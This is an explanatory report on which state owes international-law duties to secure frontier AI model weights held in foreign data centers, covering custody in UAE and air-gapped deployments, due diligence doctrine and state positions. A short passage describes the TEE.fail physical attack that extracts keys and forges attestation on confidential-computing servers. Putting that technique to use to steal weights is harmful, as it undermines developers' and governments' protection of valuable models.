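# Which state owes security duties when AI weights sit in foreign data centers

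## What a duty to secure AI weights is, and which states might owe it

A duty to secure AI weights would require a state, under international law, to take reasonable measures against the theft or leakage of the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Which state owes such a duty has become a practical question because developers of the most capable models now run them in cloud regions abroad, on machines that another company operates and in buildings that may belong to a third. When someone copies a model out of such a building, several governments will have had some power to make the theft harder. International law has rules for related problems, especially for hackers who work from a state's territory, but states disagree about whether even those rules bind them in cyberspace.

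### Weights, and why nobody can recall a stolen copy

A trained AI model of the kind behind a commercial chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, stored in files. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US government's readiness for AI-related threats, attributes the weights' value to the computing power, collected and processed data, and improvements to algorithms that go into them. In some cases, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. RAND, an American research organisation, called the weights a developer's "crown jewels" in 2024 for the same reason. The thief would still need suitable hardware and software, but not the developer's help.

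Someone who steals weights copies them, so the developer keeps the original and may not notice the theft. If a customer misuses a model, the developer can close the account, filter requests or withdraw the model from service, because the model runs on machines the developer can reach. These measures don't affect a stolen copy on someone else's machine. A court may order one holder to delete the copy, but the holder may already have passed it on.

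A duty to secure AI weights that begins only when a government learns of a theft will usually begin too late. Authorities can stop an attack on a foreign hospital by switching off the server in their country that is carrying it out, but they have nothing to switch off once stolen weights have left the country. They could still interrupt a slow transfer or help trace the thieves. The useful part of any duty over weights is therefore prevention, which governments have committed to least.

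### An example with four states

Suppose a developer incorporated in state A rents computing capacity from a cloud provider incorporated in state B. The provider's machines are in state C, in a building owned by a firm that C's government controls. The developer's weights leave the building and turn up in state D.

State A is the home state, B the provider state and C the host state. Each arguably should have prevented the loss. On the territorial basis, the duty fell on C because the weights were on its soil. On the nationality basis, it fell on A, whose company owns the weights, or B, whose company was holding them. Another view places the duty on whichever state had effective control, meaning actual power over an actor, an area or an activity, regardless of the data center's location or the company's nationality.

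Knowing who has custody of the weights, meaning the practical ability to reach and copy them, does not settle which state owes the duty. In the example, the landlord has the building, the provider has the hardware and probably the administrative systems, and the developer may have kept the encryption keys. If the developer instead gives the weights to a partner company or government that runs the model itself, another actor has custody and another state may have a claim on that actor.

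If State D's intelligence service took the weights, the complaint against D is that it committed the theft. If private criminals took them, D may owe a duty of its own because the thieves or their copy of the weights are now on its territory.

Two letters can also refer to the same state. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are headquartered in the United States, so when an American developer rents from either company, A and B are both the United States, and the choice narrows to the United States and the host state.

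### Due diligence, attribution and the duties of companies

Due diligence is a duty to take reasonable measures to prevent harm by others. Lawyers call it an obligation of conduct, meaning that a state that takes such measures has met the duty even if the harm still happens. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, an entry in the online cyber law handbook of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, collects what governments have published on the subject. Most governments that accept the duty derive it from the International Court of Justice's 1949 Corfu Channel judgment.

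Due diligence is separate from attribution, which determines when conduct counts as a state's own act. In an example published by Austria, a criminal group in one country encrypts the files of another country's foreign ministry. The victim state traces the attack and notifies the first country, whose government refuses to investigate. The victim cannot show that this government was behind the attack, but Austria considers the refusal itself a breach of due diligence. Japan and Norway value the duty because it can apply without proof of who ordered a cyber operation, and such proof is often missing.

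In the four-state example, attribution could determine whether D stole the weights or only harboured the people who did. It could also determine whether carelessness by the firm that owns the building counts as C's own, which depends on how closely C's government controls the firm.

According to the Netherlands, due diligence requires a state to act on a cyber activity when three conditions are met. First, the people behind the activity are on the state's territory, or the activity uses items or networks that are there or that the state otherwise controls. Second, the activity violates a right of another state. Third, the state required to act knows or should know about the activity. The Dutch government adds that the consequences for the injured state must be sufficiently serious, though not necessarily physical.

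This test gives a mixed result for the theft in C. The thieves used machines in C, so the territorial link is there. It is much less clear whether they violated a right of another state, because the weights belong to a company, and a company's loss is not automatically an injury to the state where it is incorporated. The test is also meant for cases where the attackers or their servers are in the host state and the victim is abroad, whereas here the victim's property is in C and the attacker may never have been there. The African Union's 2024 common position fits these facts better because, besides the duty not to let territory be used against others, it affirms that states shall protect people and companies on their territory against unlawful cyber operations by foreign states or private actors.

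A further obstacle is showing that the host state knew or should have known of the operation. Norway considers it more likely that a state should have known if the attackers used publicly known, easily detected malware than if they used something sophisticated and new. Anyone able to steal a leading model's weights from a guarded data center would probably use sophisticated tools, so the host state could plausibly say it had no means of knowing.

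Companies have different duties from states. A developer or provider may have to protect weights under national security law, export controls or its contracts, and if it fails, a regulator can fine it or a customer can sue. Due diligence is a duty that states owe to other states. If C breached it, the injured state could claim reparation or take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to bring C back into compliance. A state meets its own duty largely by imposing duties on companies and checking that they comply. If a company breaks a good law that its government enforced properly, the company is at fault, but the state may not be.

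### The power to regulate and the duty to regulate

Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's power to make rules for persons or events, and it can reach abroad. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to inspect, seize or arrest, and it normally stops at the border. State A can pass a law that requires its developers to encrypt their weights wherever they keep them, and it can fine a developer at home for ignoring the law. It cannot send inspectors into the building in C unless C agrees. State B has the same powers over the provider, with the same limit. Only C can both make rules for the building and send officials into it, although those officials may be unable to read the systems inside.

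*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, describes two grounds on which states claim jurisdiction over data centers. The country where a data center stands usually relies on territory. The country where its operator is headquartered can rely on nationality, which lets it reach data centers abroad through the operator. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is an established example of the nationality approach. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) recounts that Congress passed it after the government had trouble obtaining data that American providers stored in foreign data centers. An order under the act goes to the provider, which is answerable for it in the United States, so no American official has to enter the foreign data center.

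The rules of jurisdiction permit C to adopt a security law for data centers and A to adopt one for developers, but they do not require either state to do so. Arguments that a particular state owes a security duty tend to rely on its power to act. A separate rule is needed to establish that the state must use that power.

Due diligence is the main candidate, but its reach depends on wording that varies by government. France and Germany refer to a state's territory. Italy and the Czech Republic refer to activities in cyberspace "falling under their jurisdiction", Ireland to persons within a state's jurisdiction, and Denmark adds infrastructure under a state's effective control. The Italian or Irish wording, read broadly, could cover a home state's failure to regulate its own developer even when the weights are abroad. But "jurisdiction" in such texts may well cover less than everything a state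 could legislate on, and none of these governments was writing about AI models.

Human rights law is another possible source of the duty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human rights law does not directly bind private AI developers, but that states have a positive obligation to protect life, which requires them to take precautions against dangerous AI whether the designer is public or private. To apply this obligation to the security of weights, one must also show that a leak would threaten lives and establish whose lives a given state has to protect. The argument is most persuasive for models that could help with mass-casualty attacks, and gives little support for a duty to secure an ordinary commercial model.

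### Whether due diligence binds states in cyberspace

In 2013, the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts, a small body of specialists from selected member states, accepted that international law applies to what states do with information technology. Its report also mentioned certain expectations regarding due diligence (Gronke and Steinbrecher 2026, *International law*). The dispute goes back to 2015, when the next group separated international law from a list of voluntary norms of responsible behaviour and put the central sentence on due diligence among the norms. Under norm 13(c), states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" by digital means. A follow-up report in 2021 described an expectation that a state will take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to end such activity.

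Voluntary expectations and binding rules were never completely separated. Paragraph 28 of the 2015 report, which sets out views on how international law applies, contains a similar sentence about private actors. That sentence also uses the word "should", but Japan cites it in support of a legal duty. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's institute for disarmament research, observes that delegations discussing the subject still mix the two.

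A sizeable group of states treats the duty as law. In 2019, France called it a customary obligation, and the Netherlands described it as an obligation in its own right while acknowledging that not all countries agree. Germany recognized the duty as law in 2021. CCDCOE, which shares their view, counts twelve such states in its main text, and its collection includes similar statements from Austria, Costa Rica, Denmark, Ireland, Romania and the African Union. The count of twelve is slightly high, because it includes Australia, which writes only that a state "should" take reasonable steps. States that recognize the duty argue that it comes with sovereignty, because a state that claims exclusive control over its territory has to answer for what happens there, including on computers. Estonia adds that without the duty, victims would be defenceless whenever they could not prove who was behind an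 attack.

The United Kingdom and Israel disagree because of how customary law forms. A customary rule needs consistent state practice and *opinio juris*, the conviction that the law requires that practice. The British government argued in 2021 that the description of norm 13(c) as non-binding indicates that there is not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule for cyberspace. But Canada, which is still undecided, has pointed out that agreeing on a voluntary norm does not rule out a binding one alongside it. Israel argued in 2020 that due diligence developed largely in environmental law, where a government typically controls or at least oversees the harmful activity, such as a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised.

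That last argument is weaker for weights than for cyber operations in general. A large AI data center has a fixed address, a known owner and an electricity connection that some authority approved. In the four-state example, the owner also answers to the government. For the purposes of regulation, the data center is more like the power plant than the scattered networks that Israel had in mind.

Whether a state has a duty to secure AI weights depends largely on whether an old general rule applies to a new field by default or has to be established there separately. In *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, Coco and de Souza Dias object to the "all-or-nothing" form of the debate, in which either states have agreed to a rule of cyber due diligence or no duty of care exists. They see a patchwork of protective obligations from several parts of international law. If they are right, a state that rejects the cyber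 rule may still owe a duty under another, and anyone who claims that a state must secure weights has to specify which obligation requires it.

The camps also differ less in what governments expect in practice than their labels suggest. CCDCOE's collection includes the following positions.

| Position | Status of the duty | Knowledge required | Measures before any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway (2021) | Binding | Knew or should have known | No general duty to prevent or to monitor |
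| Costa Rica (2023) | Binding | Knew or should have known | Basic protective measures within its means, no general monitoring |
| Ireland (2023) | Binding | Actual, in some cases constructive | Reasonable steps against an identifiable risk |
| Austria (2024) | Binding | Is or should be aware | Minimum public infrastructure and capacity, no constant monitoring |
| African Union (2024) | Binding | Knows or should know | Feasible measures to prevent or halt, according to capacity |
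| New Zealand (2020) | Not yet convinced | Actual only, if the duty were binding | No duty to prevent all malicious use |
| United States (2021) | Practice and *opinio juris* not identified | Notification | None stated; reasonable steps once notified |

The American and Norwegian positions lead to much the same conduct when someone has reported a theft in progress. Norway and Ireland both regard the duty as law, but Norway accepts less than Ireland does when it comes to security measures before an attack. Ireland's wording is more promising for weights, because a government warned that a particular data center is a target knows of an identifiable risk. However, Ireland was describing people within a state's jurisdiction who plan to harm others abroad, not thieves operating from outside it.

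### Positions up to 2026

An open-ended working group of all UN member states discussed these questions from 2021 to 2025. Digital Watch reported that, towards the end, delegations complained that the group's text did not adequately reflect due diligence. A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, has since taken over. It inherits the eleven norms of 2015 as voluntary norms, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*.

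States discussed international law on 22 July 2026, during the Mechanism's first substantive session. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) is a machine-made transcript, not an official record. In it, Switzerland, speaking for 33 states including France, Germany, the Netherlands and Canada, proposed due diligence as a topic for structured discussion, saying that important questions about how the law applies remained open. The European Union listed due diligence among the rules that already apply, and Estonia called it an obligation. The United Kingdom named several areas of law that need more detailed work but did not mention due diligence. Israel repeated that nobody should presume that rules from physical domains carry over to cyberspace.

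Russia argued instead that voluntary rules are insufficient and should become binding through a new convention, and China and Iran spoke favourably of its draft. Its position implies that the norms are not law today, which on that point brings Russia close to the British reading of norm 13(c). The United Kingdom, however, wants the work to concentrate on existing law, and France called the debate on new binding standards secondary. Earlier in the year, Opinio Juris' *International Cyber Law Strategy for the UN Global Mechanism* (2026) had cited persistent disagreements and little room for negotiation, and had proposed annual reports on states' legal practice, including their published positions.

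The US text in the table comes from the UN General Assembly's *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021) and is the most recent US position in CCDCOE's collection. The United States may have stated a newer position on 22 July 2026, when it was on the list of speakers for the afternoon.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, the two Gulf states that matter most for planned data centers, have been much less specific. The EU counts more than 100 states that have now published positions on international law in cyberspace, alone or as members of a group. CCDCOE's collection on due diligence has no entry for either Gulf state, and neither spoke at the morning meeting on 22 July. Saudi Arabia told the working group, in an undated statement, that international law applies to the digital space "in principle". When the group held its final session in July 2025, Alriyadh Daily's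 *Saudi Arabia Affirms Its Support for Efforts to Strengthen International Cooperation* (2025) reported Saudi support for cooperation in general terms. This evidence is not enough to show that either government has accepted or rejected a binding duty of cyber due diligence.

No known treaty assigns a duty to secure AI weights to the host state, the home state, the provider state or anyone else. The newest global treaty on cybersecurity-related matters, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, opened for signature in October 2025 and had 78 signatories by Russia's count in July 2026, but it deals with crime and the pursuit of criminals. No delegation at the morning meeting mentioned model weights. This finding is provisional because it is based on the lack of a known example, not on a survey of treaty texts. An unpublished agreement between two governments could also contain a security clause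 that would not come up in public debate.

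## How frontier weights are held in foreign data centers

A developer that runs a model in a foreign data center normally has to place a copy of the weights there. The model runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. The GPUs read the weights from their own memory for every piece of text they produce, and fetching the weights from abroad each time would be far too slow. The operator therefore loads a copy into the GPUs' memory, usually from another copy stored nearby.

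Developers rarely publish where copies of their weights are held. They do publish where they store and process customers' data, because banks, hospitals and governments often need to know this before they can buy. Much of the evidence about where weights are located comes from these disclosures, and it has to be read with the understanding that they were written to inform customers about their data.

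In the four-state example, several companies share custody of the weights, and each can reach them in a different way. The landlord could let someone remove a machine or attach a device to it. The company that runs the hardware replaces drives and controls the software that starts the machines. Cloud administrators, who often work remotely, may be able to copy the weights without going near the building.

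Encryption protects weights well while they are stored on a drive or moving between machines. A data center owner who removes an encrypted drive cannot read the weights without the key. But GPUs cannot ordinarily compute with encrypted weights, so the system has to decrypt them before the model can run. Someone with enough control over the machine may then be able to read the weights without the key.

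### Stargate UAE: a developer's cluster in a local firm's building

Stargate UAE is a cluster of AI computers under construction in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, announced it in May 2025 as the first foreign site of Stargate, its programme for building very large data centers. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI gave a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt and said it expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026. The partners are the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, the American companies Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

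Gulf News' *Stargate UAE* quotes an Abu Dhabi Media Office statement on each company's role. G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia would supply its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems. Cisco would provide network connections and "zero-trust" security, a design in which no user or device gets access just for being inside the network. The statement also named SoftBank but did not specify its role.

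This is close to the four-state example, with the UAE as the host state and the United States as both home state and provider state. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Sky News Arabia's *كيف أصبحت الإمارات لاعباً رئيسياً في الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* describes Khazna, G42's data-center arm, as the group's vehicle for building digital infrastructure. G42 or Khazna is therefore the likely landlord, but the partners' announcements cover only construction and operation. They don't specify who will own the finished building or on what terms OpenAI and Oracle will occupy it.

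The phrase "operated by OpenAI and Oracle" also leaves unclear how the two companies divide the work. Oracle could run the machines and cloud software while OpenAI manages only its models, or OpenAI's engineers could control much more of the system. In October 2025, OpenAI's infrastructure chief, Peter Hoeschele, called Oracle "our one-stop-shop for any country" and said it understood OpenAI's internal security standards, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Oracle Helping Handle Chip Export Controls* (2025). His remarks suggest that Oracle does a good deal of the practical work abroad to standards that OpenAI sets, but they do not show who will hold the keys to the weights in Abu Dhabi.

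Other suppliers may need access too. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, said of data centers in general in November 2026 that protection has to extend "to every vendor with remote access to its systems" (Khaleej Times, *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach*, 2026). A company that maintains network equipment or GPUs from abroad has no reason to see the weights, but a thief who takes over its account may get closer to them.

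#### Whether it is running

By early December 2026, no public source had clearly confirmed that Stargate UAE had started up. In September, Reuters reported that the first 200 megawatts were still due that year. G42 told Reuters that work on the wider campus was progressing as planned, and OpenAI spoke of "good progress". In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the 200-megawatt phase as almost finished. In mid-November, Gulf News' *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence* still called the site "under construction".

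*OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*, from the technology site tbreak, reports that the Stargate UAE cluster is starting to come online in phases and credits this to Middle East AI News. But that outlet's own article on the same OpenAI launch, *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*, mentions Stargate UAE only as a project announced in 2025. The better-supported reading is that the first phase was close to completion but not yet known to be in service.

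OpenAI has not announced which weights it will keep in the UAE. In its launch statement, it described bringing its tools to the country's government, hospitals and schools, and providing computing capacity for users within 2,000 miles. This suggests the site will run finished models for customers, though it could also train new ones. The difference matters for security because a cluster that serves customers needs the weights of models already on sale, while a training cluster also holds intermediate copies of models that nobody outside the company has seen.

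Plans beyond the first gigawatt are much less settled. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that Stargate UAE is the first part of a 5-gigawatt campus that could, at full capacity, use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. After Iranian attacks on data centers in the Gulf, officials began to revise the design. Four of Reuters' sources expected a network of sites across the country instead of one campus, and officials were considering putting some of it underground. If OpenAI served its models from several of those sites, it would need a copy of the weights at each, with more guards, technicians and possibly landlords around them.

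### OpenAI's models in a foreign cloud region

OpenAI's models could run in the UAE before Stargate was ready because Microsoft already had a cloud region there, which is a group of data centers offered to customers as one location. In November 2025, Microsoft wrote that it was using its GPUs in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft itself, along with open-source models.

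Export licences from the Biden administration had let Microsoft build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more, in the form of GB300 GPUs. Fortune (2025) reported the earlier figure as "more than 21,000" processors, but the number of physical chips is lower, because Microsoft was expressing computing power in A100s and its stock included newer chips that each count for more than one.

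Microsoft's statement that it would "provide access" does not alone prove that every model it named had weights in the UAE, because an application running in Abu Dhabi could pass a customer's question to a model in another country. The evidence is firmer for OpenAI's models. In August 2026, OpenAI began to offer "inference residency" in the UAE. It promises eligible business and university customers that GPUs inside the country will handle inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers.

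At the end of August, OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* listed only one model for the UAE, GPT-5.2. By late November, it listed the GPT-5.6 family, which is no longer OpenAI's newest. OpenAI wrote the page for customers concerned about their own data and doesn't mention weights there. But GPUs need a model's weights to run it, so OpenAI or its provider must have working copies of these models in the UAE.

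OpenAI does not identify the data center, but Microsoft's UAE region is the most likely location. When OpenAI opened data storage in the UAE in November 2025, it stored customers' data in Microsoft's Azure data centers and left open using its own local infrastructure later (Middle East AI News' *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers*). In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a list of the companies that process customer data on its behalf. Microsoft was the only cloud-infrastructure company listed with a UAE location. Oracle's entry covered six countries, but not the UAE. The list is slightly older than the inference service, so OpenAI may have added a provider before the service began.

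If the provider is Microsoft, it runs the hardware and administers the cloud, while OpenAI manages the service on top. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models itself, so it may well hold a copy as a seller as well as a host. It is less certain who owns the building. Sky News Arabia puts Microsoft's capital spending on data centers in the UAE at more than $4.6 billion up to the end of 2025, which could have gone into its own buildings or into machines in rented ones. Khazna, a wholesale provider, leases large amounts of data-center space to companies that install their own equipment, so a foreign cloud region can also have a local landlord.

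Some of the systems that control these machines are outside the UAE. OpenAI warns customers that authentication, request routing and coordination between services may take place elsewhere. An intruder who takes over one of those systems in another country might be able to reach the machines in the UAE, depending on how well the companies have separated them. The intruder could then steal the weights without anyone at the UAE site having let them in.

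Local companies can also administer part of a foreign cloud. Core42, a G42 company, runs a service on Microsoft's Azure with UAE-specific controls for data residency, monitoring and security. More than 47 Abu Dhabi government entities use it, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE pushes sovereign AI as regulated sectors accelerate adoption* (2026). Core42 describes the service as a way for customers to control their data and applications, and nothing it has announced about the service implies access to the weights of OpenAI's or Microsoft's models.

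### Moving weights to the UAE and giving them to G42

The possibility of G42 itself receiving weights arose from its partnership with Microsoft. In April 2024, the two companies announced that Microsoft would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, would join its board. A month later, in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, Smith said the deal could progress to a second phase involving the export of important AI components, including model weights. This phase had no firm timeline, and the companies had not decided how to protect the weights.

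At the time, no US regulation restricted the export of AI models themselves, although the Commerce Department required licences for AI chips in several regions and the deal needed its approval. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Reuters he feared Chinese espionage in the UAE and said Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing. Microsoft said the agreement contained safeguards, including assurances from each company to its own government, but it did not publish them.

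Smith acknowledged that weights could not then be encrypted while in use, and he estimated that promising methods were at least a year away. As an alternative, Microsoft had considered a "vault within a vault," a physically separate part of the data center for the AI chips and the weights, with restricted entry. A local company could then own the building and guard its outer doors while Microsoft decided who entered the inner rooms. That company would have much less custody of the weights than its ownership of the building suggests. Smith presented the vault as an option and did not claim that Microsoft had built one.

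"Exporting weights" can describe two different steps. Microsoft can send weights to the UAE but keep them on machines it runs, so that it stays in charge of them. It can also give the weights to G42 to run, and G42 could then copy them without breaking into anything. There is good evidence that American developers' weights have been in the UAE since 2026 at the latest, but no comparable public evidence that G42 has received the weights of a leading closed model (one whose developer does not publish the weights). Middle East AI News lists G42 among the customers in its reporting on OpenAI's UAE services.

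### Weights on a partner's own premises

Some governments and companies do not want to send their data to anyone else's cloud, so the model must run on their own premises. Google has offered its Gemini models this way since 2025 through Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud software for on-site machines. One edition is air-gapped, meaning it works without any connection to the internet or to Google.

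When the system is air-gapped, the customer is a partner that runs the model itself or through a contractor and controls the building and the machines. Google cannot monitor the system for unusual copying, and has no more remote control over the model than it would over a stolen copy. New versions have to arrive through a controlled transfer, such as on a drive carried in by hand.

An air gap also affects where the encryption keys are kept. With an ordinary connection, a developer can keep the key at home and release it only when a machine abroad requests it and passes certain checks. A permanently disconnected machine cannot send that request, so whatever it needs to decrypt the weights must already be on site, preferably inside hardware that the partner cannot open. The partner then has the encrypted weights, the machine that decrypts them and the device that stores the key in one building.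 Only the design of that hardware and the contract prevent the partner from extracting the weights.

Disconnecting the machines makes theft harder for outsiders. A hacker abroad cannot reach an air-gapped machine with a stolen password, and has to get into the building or recruit somebody who works there. But disconnection also increases dependence on the partner. Google offers a product that holds weights this way, though that does not establish which foreign customers hold current versions of Gemini.

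### What confidential computing can and cannot do

Confidential computing addresses the gap Smith described by using hardware to protect data during processing. The chip sets aside a protected area that the machine's owner and administrators are not supposed to be able to read. It then produces a signed report of the hardware and software in that area, a step called attestation. The developer's key server checks the report and sends the decryption key only if the hardware and software match what the developer approved. The chip then decrypts the weights and runs the model inside the protected area.

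With this method, a developer could keep the keys in its home country while the weights run on another company's machines. A cloud administrator could still switch off the model or delete the encrypted files, but could not simply copy usable weights. The chip still calculates with decrypted numbers, so the protection is weaker than the common phrase "encryption in use" suggests. In Nvidia's H100, the company's first GPU with this feature, data is encrypted as it enters and leaves the chip, and barriers inside the chip block outside access to the decrypted contents of its memory.

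The largest models run on many GPUs, so the connections between the chips also need protection. Nvidia added this protection with its Blackwell generation. In January 2026, it presented the next generation, Vera Rubin, as its first system to extend confidential computing across an entire rack, including the CPUs that direct the GPUs. The GB300 systems planned for Stargate UAE and licensed for Microsoft's region are Blackwell systems, so either site may be unable to run a very large model entirely inside such protection.

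Confidential computing remains vulnerable to people with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers at institutions including Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. With those keys they could forge attestation reports, including for setups with Nvidia GPUs, so that an unprotected machine would pass as a protected one. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope for the technology. An ordinary intruder would struggle to carry out the attack unnoticed, but a landlord or partner housing the machines would have plenty of time.

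Confidential computing also cannot help if the approved software has a flaw that leaks the weights, or if a dishonest employee of the developer approves the wrong software. It does not stop someone from asking a model a very large number of questions and training an imitation on the answers, although that does not yield the weights themselves. It mainly affects custody by reducing the number of people who could copy the weights. The developer then depends on the chip maker, its own staff and whoever controls physical access.

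Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has said in its announcements about the UAE that confidential computing protects the weights there. Middle East AI News reported that customers' data in the UAE is encrypted at rest and in transit, which does not cover the time when the model is running. The companies may use stronger protection for weights and keep the details private for security reasons.

### How much is still in the United States

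Commentators often describe the leading closed models as mostly hosted in the United States, and OpenAI's services give this some support. When OpenAI extended data storage to ten regions in late 2025, it guaranteed in-region inference only in the United States, as VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data*. It extended the inference guarantee to Europe in January 2026, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025), and to the UAE in August. Customers who buy ChatGPT Enterprise through Amazon's marketplace can still get this guarantee only for the United States.

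Weights may be present in a country even without a guarantee. For example, OpenAI may run a model in Japan on most days without promising any customer that it always will. OpenAI's July 2026 list names cloud-infrastructure companies with processing locations in 24 countries outside the United States, including Microsoft, which has locations in 22 of them. Some of those locations may only store files or direct traffic, so the list can't be used to set a reliable minimum for the number of countries with weights.

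The evidence fits a pattern in which the United States has the newest models and most of the training, while foreign data centers receive selected models for customers who need them nearby. The UAE service fits this pattern because it started with GPT-5.2 when the GPT-5.6 family was already available elsewhere. The share of copies held in the United States is unknown because developers do not publish an inventory.

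### Who has custody in each arrangement

In the table, "documented" refers to services already on offer, "announced" to plans, and "inferred" to conclusions drawn from how the systems work or from indirect evidence.

| | Developer's cluster in a local building: Stargate UAE | Foreign cloud region: OpenAI's models in the UAE | Partner's premises: air-gapped Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | G42 builds it (announced) and probably owns it (inferred) | Microsoft or a local landlord (inferred) | The partner (documented) |
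| Hardware | OpenAI and Oracle (announced) | Microsoft (inferred) | The partner or its contractor (documented) |
| Cloud administration | OpenAI and Oracle, division not public | Microsoft, with OpenAI managing its own service (inferred) | The partner or its contractor, with no remote access for Google (documented) |
| Encryption keys | Not public | Not public | On site, preferably in hardware closed to the partner (inferred) |
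| Weights there in late 2026 | Not confirmed | GPT-5.6 family (inferred from documented GPU location) | Gemini models on offer (documented), versions at each foreign site not public |

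## The case for the host state

The territorial basis places the duty on the state where the data center stands, which is C in the four-state example. The strongest version of the argument is that a state that bars all other governments from policing its territory must answer for what happens there, because nobody else can act. The main legal authority for this argument is a dispute over naval mines.

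### The Corfu Channel judgment

On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through the Corfu Strait, along a channel in Albanian waters that the British navy had cleared of mines in 1944 and checked again in early 1945. One destroyer, the Saumarez, struck a mine, and the other, the Volage, struck a second while towing her. The International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), an unofficial summary of the judgment, reports 45 dead and 42 wounded. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same channel.

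In the *Corfu Channel case* (1949), the International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. The United Kingdom hardly pursued its claim that Albania, which had no navy, had done it. It argued instead that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance, relying on a former Yugoslav naval officer who said he had watched two minesweepers load mines. The court found this evidence insufficient for such a serious charge. The British case therefore rested on the claim that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

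The court held that a state's control of its territory does not alone prove that it knew what happened there or shift the burden of proof to it. But exclusive control makes it hard for the victim to collect direct evidence, so the court let the victim rely on inferences, provided they left no room for reasonable doubt. A state in Albania's position also cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. It must explain, up to a point, how it used its means of finding out.

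Strong circumstantial evidence suggested that Albania knew about the mines. Albania had watched the strait closely, demanded that foreign ships ask permission to pass, and fired in the direction of British cruisers in May 1946. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the minelayers would have needed at least two hours in the area. In January 1949, the court's experts sent a motor ship without lights past the coast on a moonless night, and observers at a monastery where Albania had kept a lookout post saw and heard it. The court held, by 11 votes to 5, that Albania was responsible because it must have known of the mines and had warned nobody.

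The court based Albania's duty to warn partly on the principle that no state may knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Governments now cite this principle in support of due diligence in cyberspace.

The court also ruled unanimously that the British navy had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the strait in November without consent. It accepted that Albania had completely failed to carry out its duties after the explosions, but treated this only as an extenuating circumstance for Britain. This part of the judgment supports the host-state case at least as much as the famous sentence. If the victim of a minefield may not enter to clear it, state A may not send a security team into C to protect a model, however careless C has been. Only C can act on the site or let someone else do so.

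### Rule 6 of the Tallinn Manual

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the best-known attempt to restate these duties for computers. Legal experts wrote it at the invitation of the NATO cyber centre in Tallinn. Jensen (2018), one of the experts, reports that every rule needed the agreement of all of them and that more than fifty states took part in meetings to comment on the text. The manual has no legal force of its own, so states can reject it if they doubt that cyber due diligence binds them.

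Under Rule 6, a state "must exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory" to be used for certain cyber operations. The experts chose "must" where the UN's expert group had written "should". They agreed that the duty applies once a state knows of the harm or objectively should have known. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end the operation, but lets it choose how.

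The duty to secure weights depends mostly on what happens before that moment, but in the experts' view a state need not take preventive measures or monitor its networks for possible harm. Jensen illustrates the difficulty with the example of terrorists who attack one country through another's networks. He points out that the countries involved will probably learn of the attack only after the victim has suffered enough to investigate it. If the attack were a theft of weights, the thieves would already have their copy by then.

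Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, argues that due diligence requires more. He says a state must have laws against the main cybercrimes and the powers to investigate them, protect its own critical infrastructure, and set up an emergency response team. He leaves states discretion over how they do this, and he considers a minimum standard of IT security for critical infrastructure to be only emerging. Austria lends this reading some support in its published position in CCDCOE's collection, where it measures a state against an average "good government" and allows the standard to change with new technology and new risk assessments. On that view, a government that invites some of the world's most valuable software into its country could owe more care than it did before. The host-state case needs something like Kreuzer's reading, because under the Tallinn experts' reading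 C could wait to act until someone reported a theft.

Rule 6 also covers "territory or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control". In the four-state example, C's government controls the firm that owns the building, but the clause adds little because the building is already on C's territory. The clause matters more for machines abroad. Schmitt, who edited both editions of the manual, quotes the first as covering only infrastructure under a state's "exclusive governmental control". The second edition dropped "exclusive". In commentary from that edition that Kreuzer quotes, the experts add that when two states control the same infrastructure, such as a cyber operations facility they run together, both owe the duty. If A's government ran some of the machines in C, A would therefore owe a duty alongside C. It would not be enough for A's companies to run them, because the clause refers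 to control by a government.

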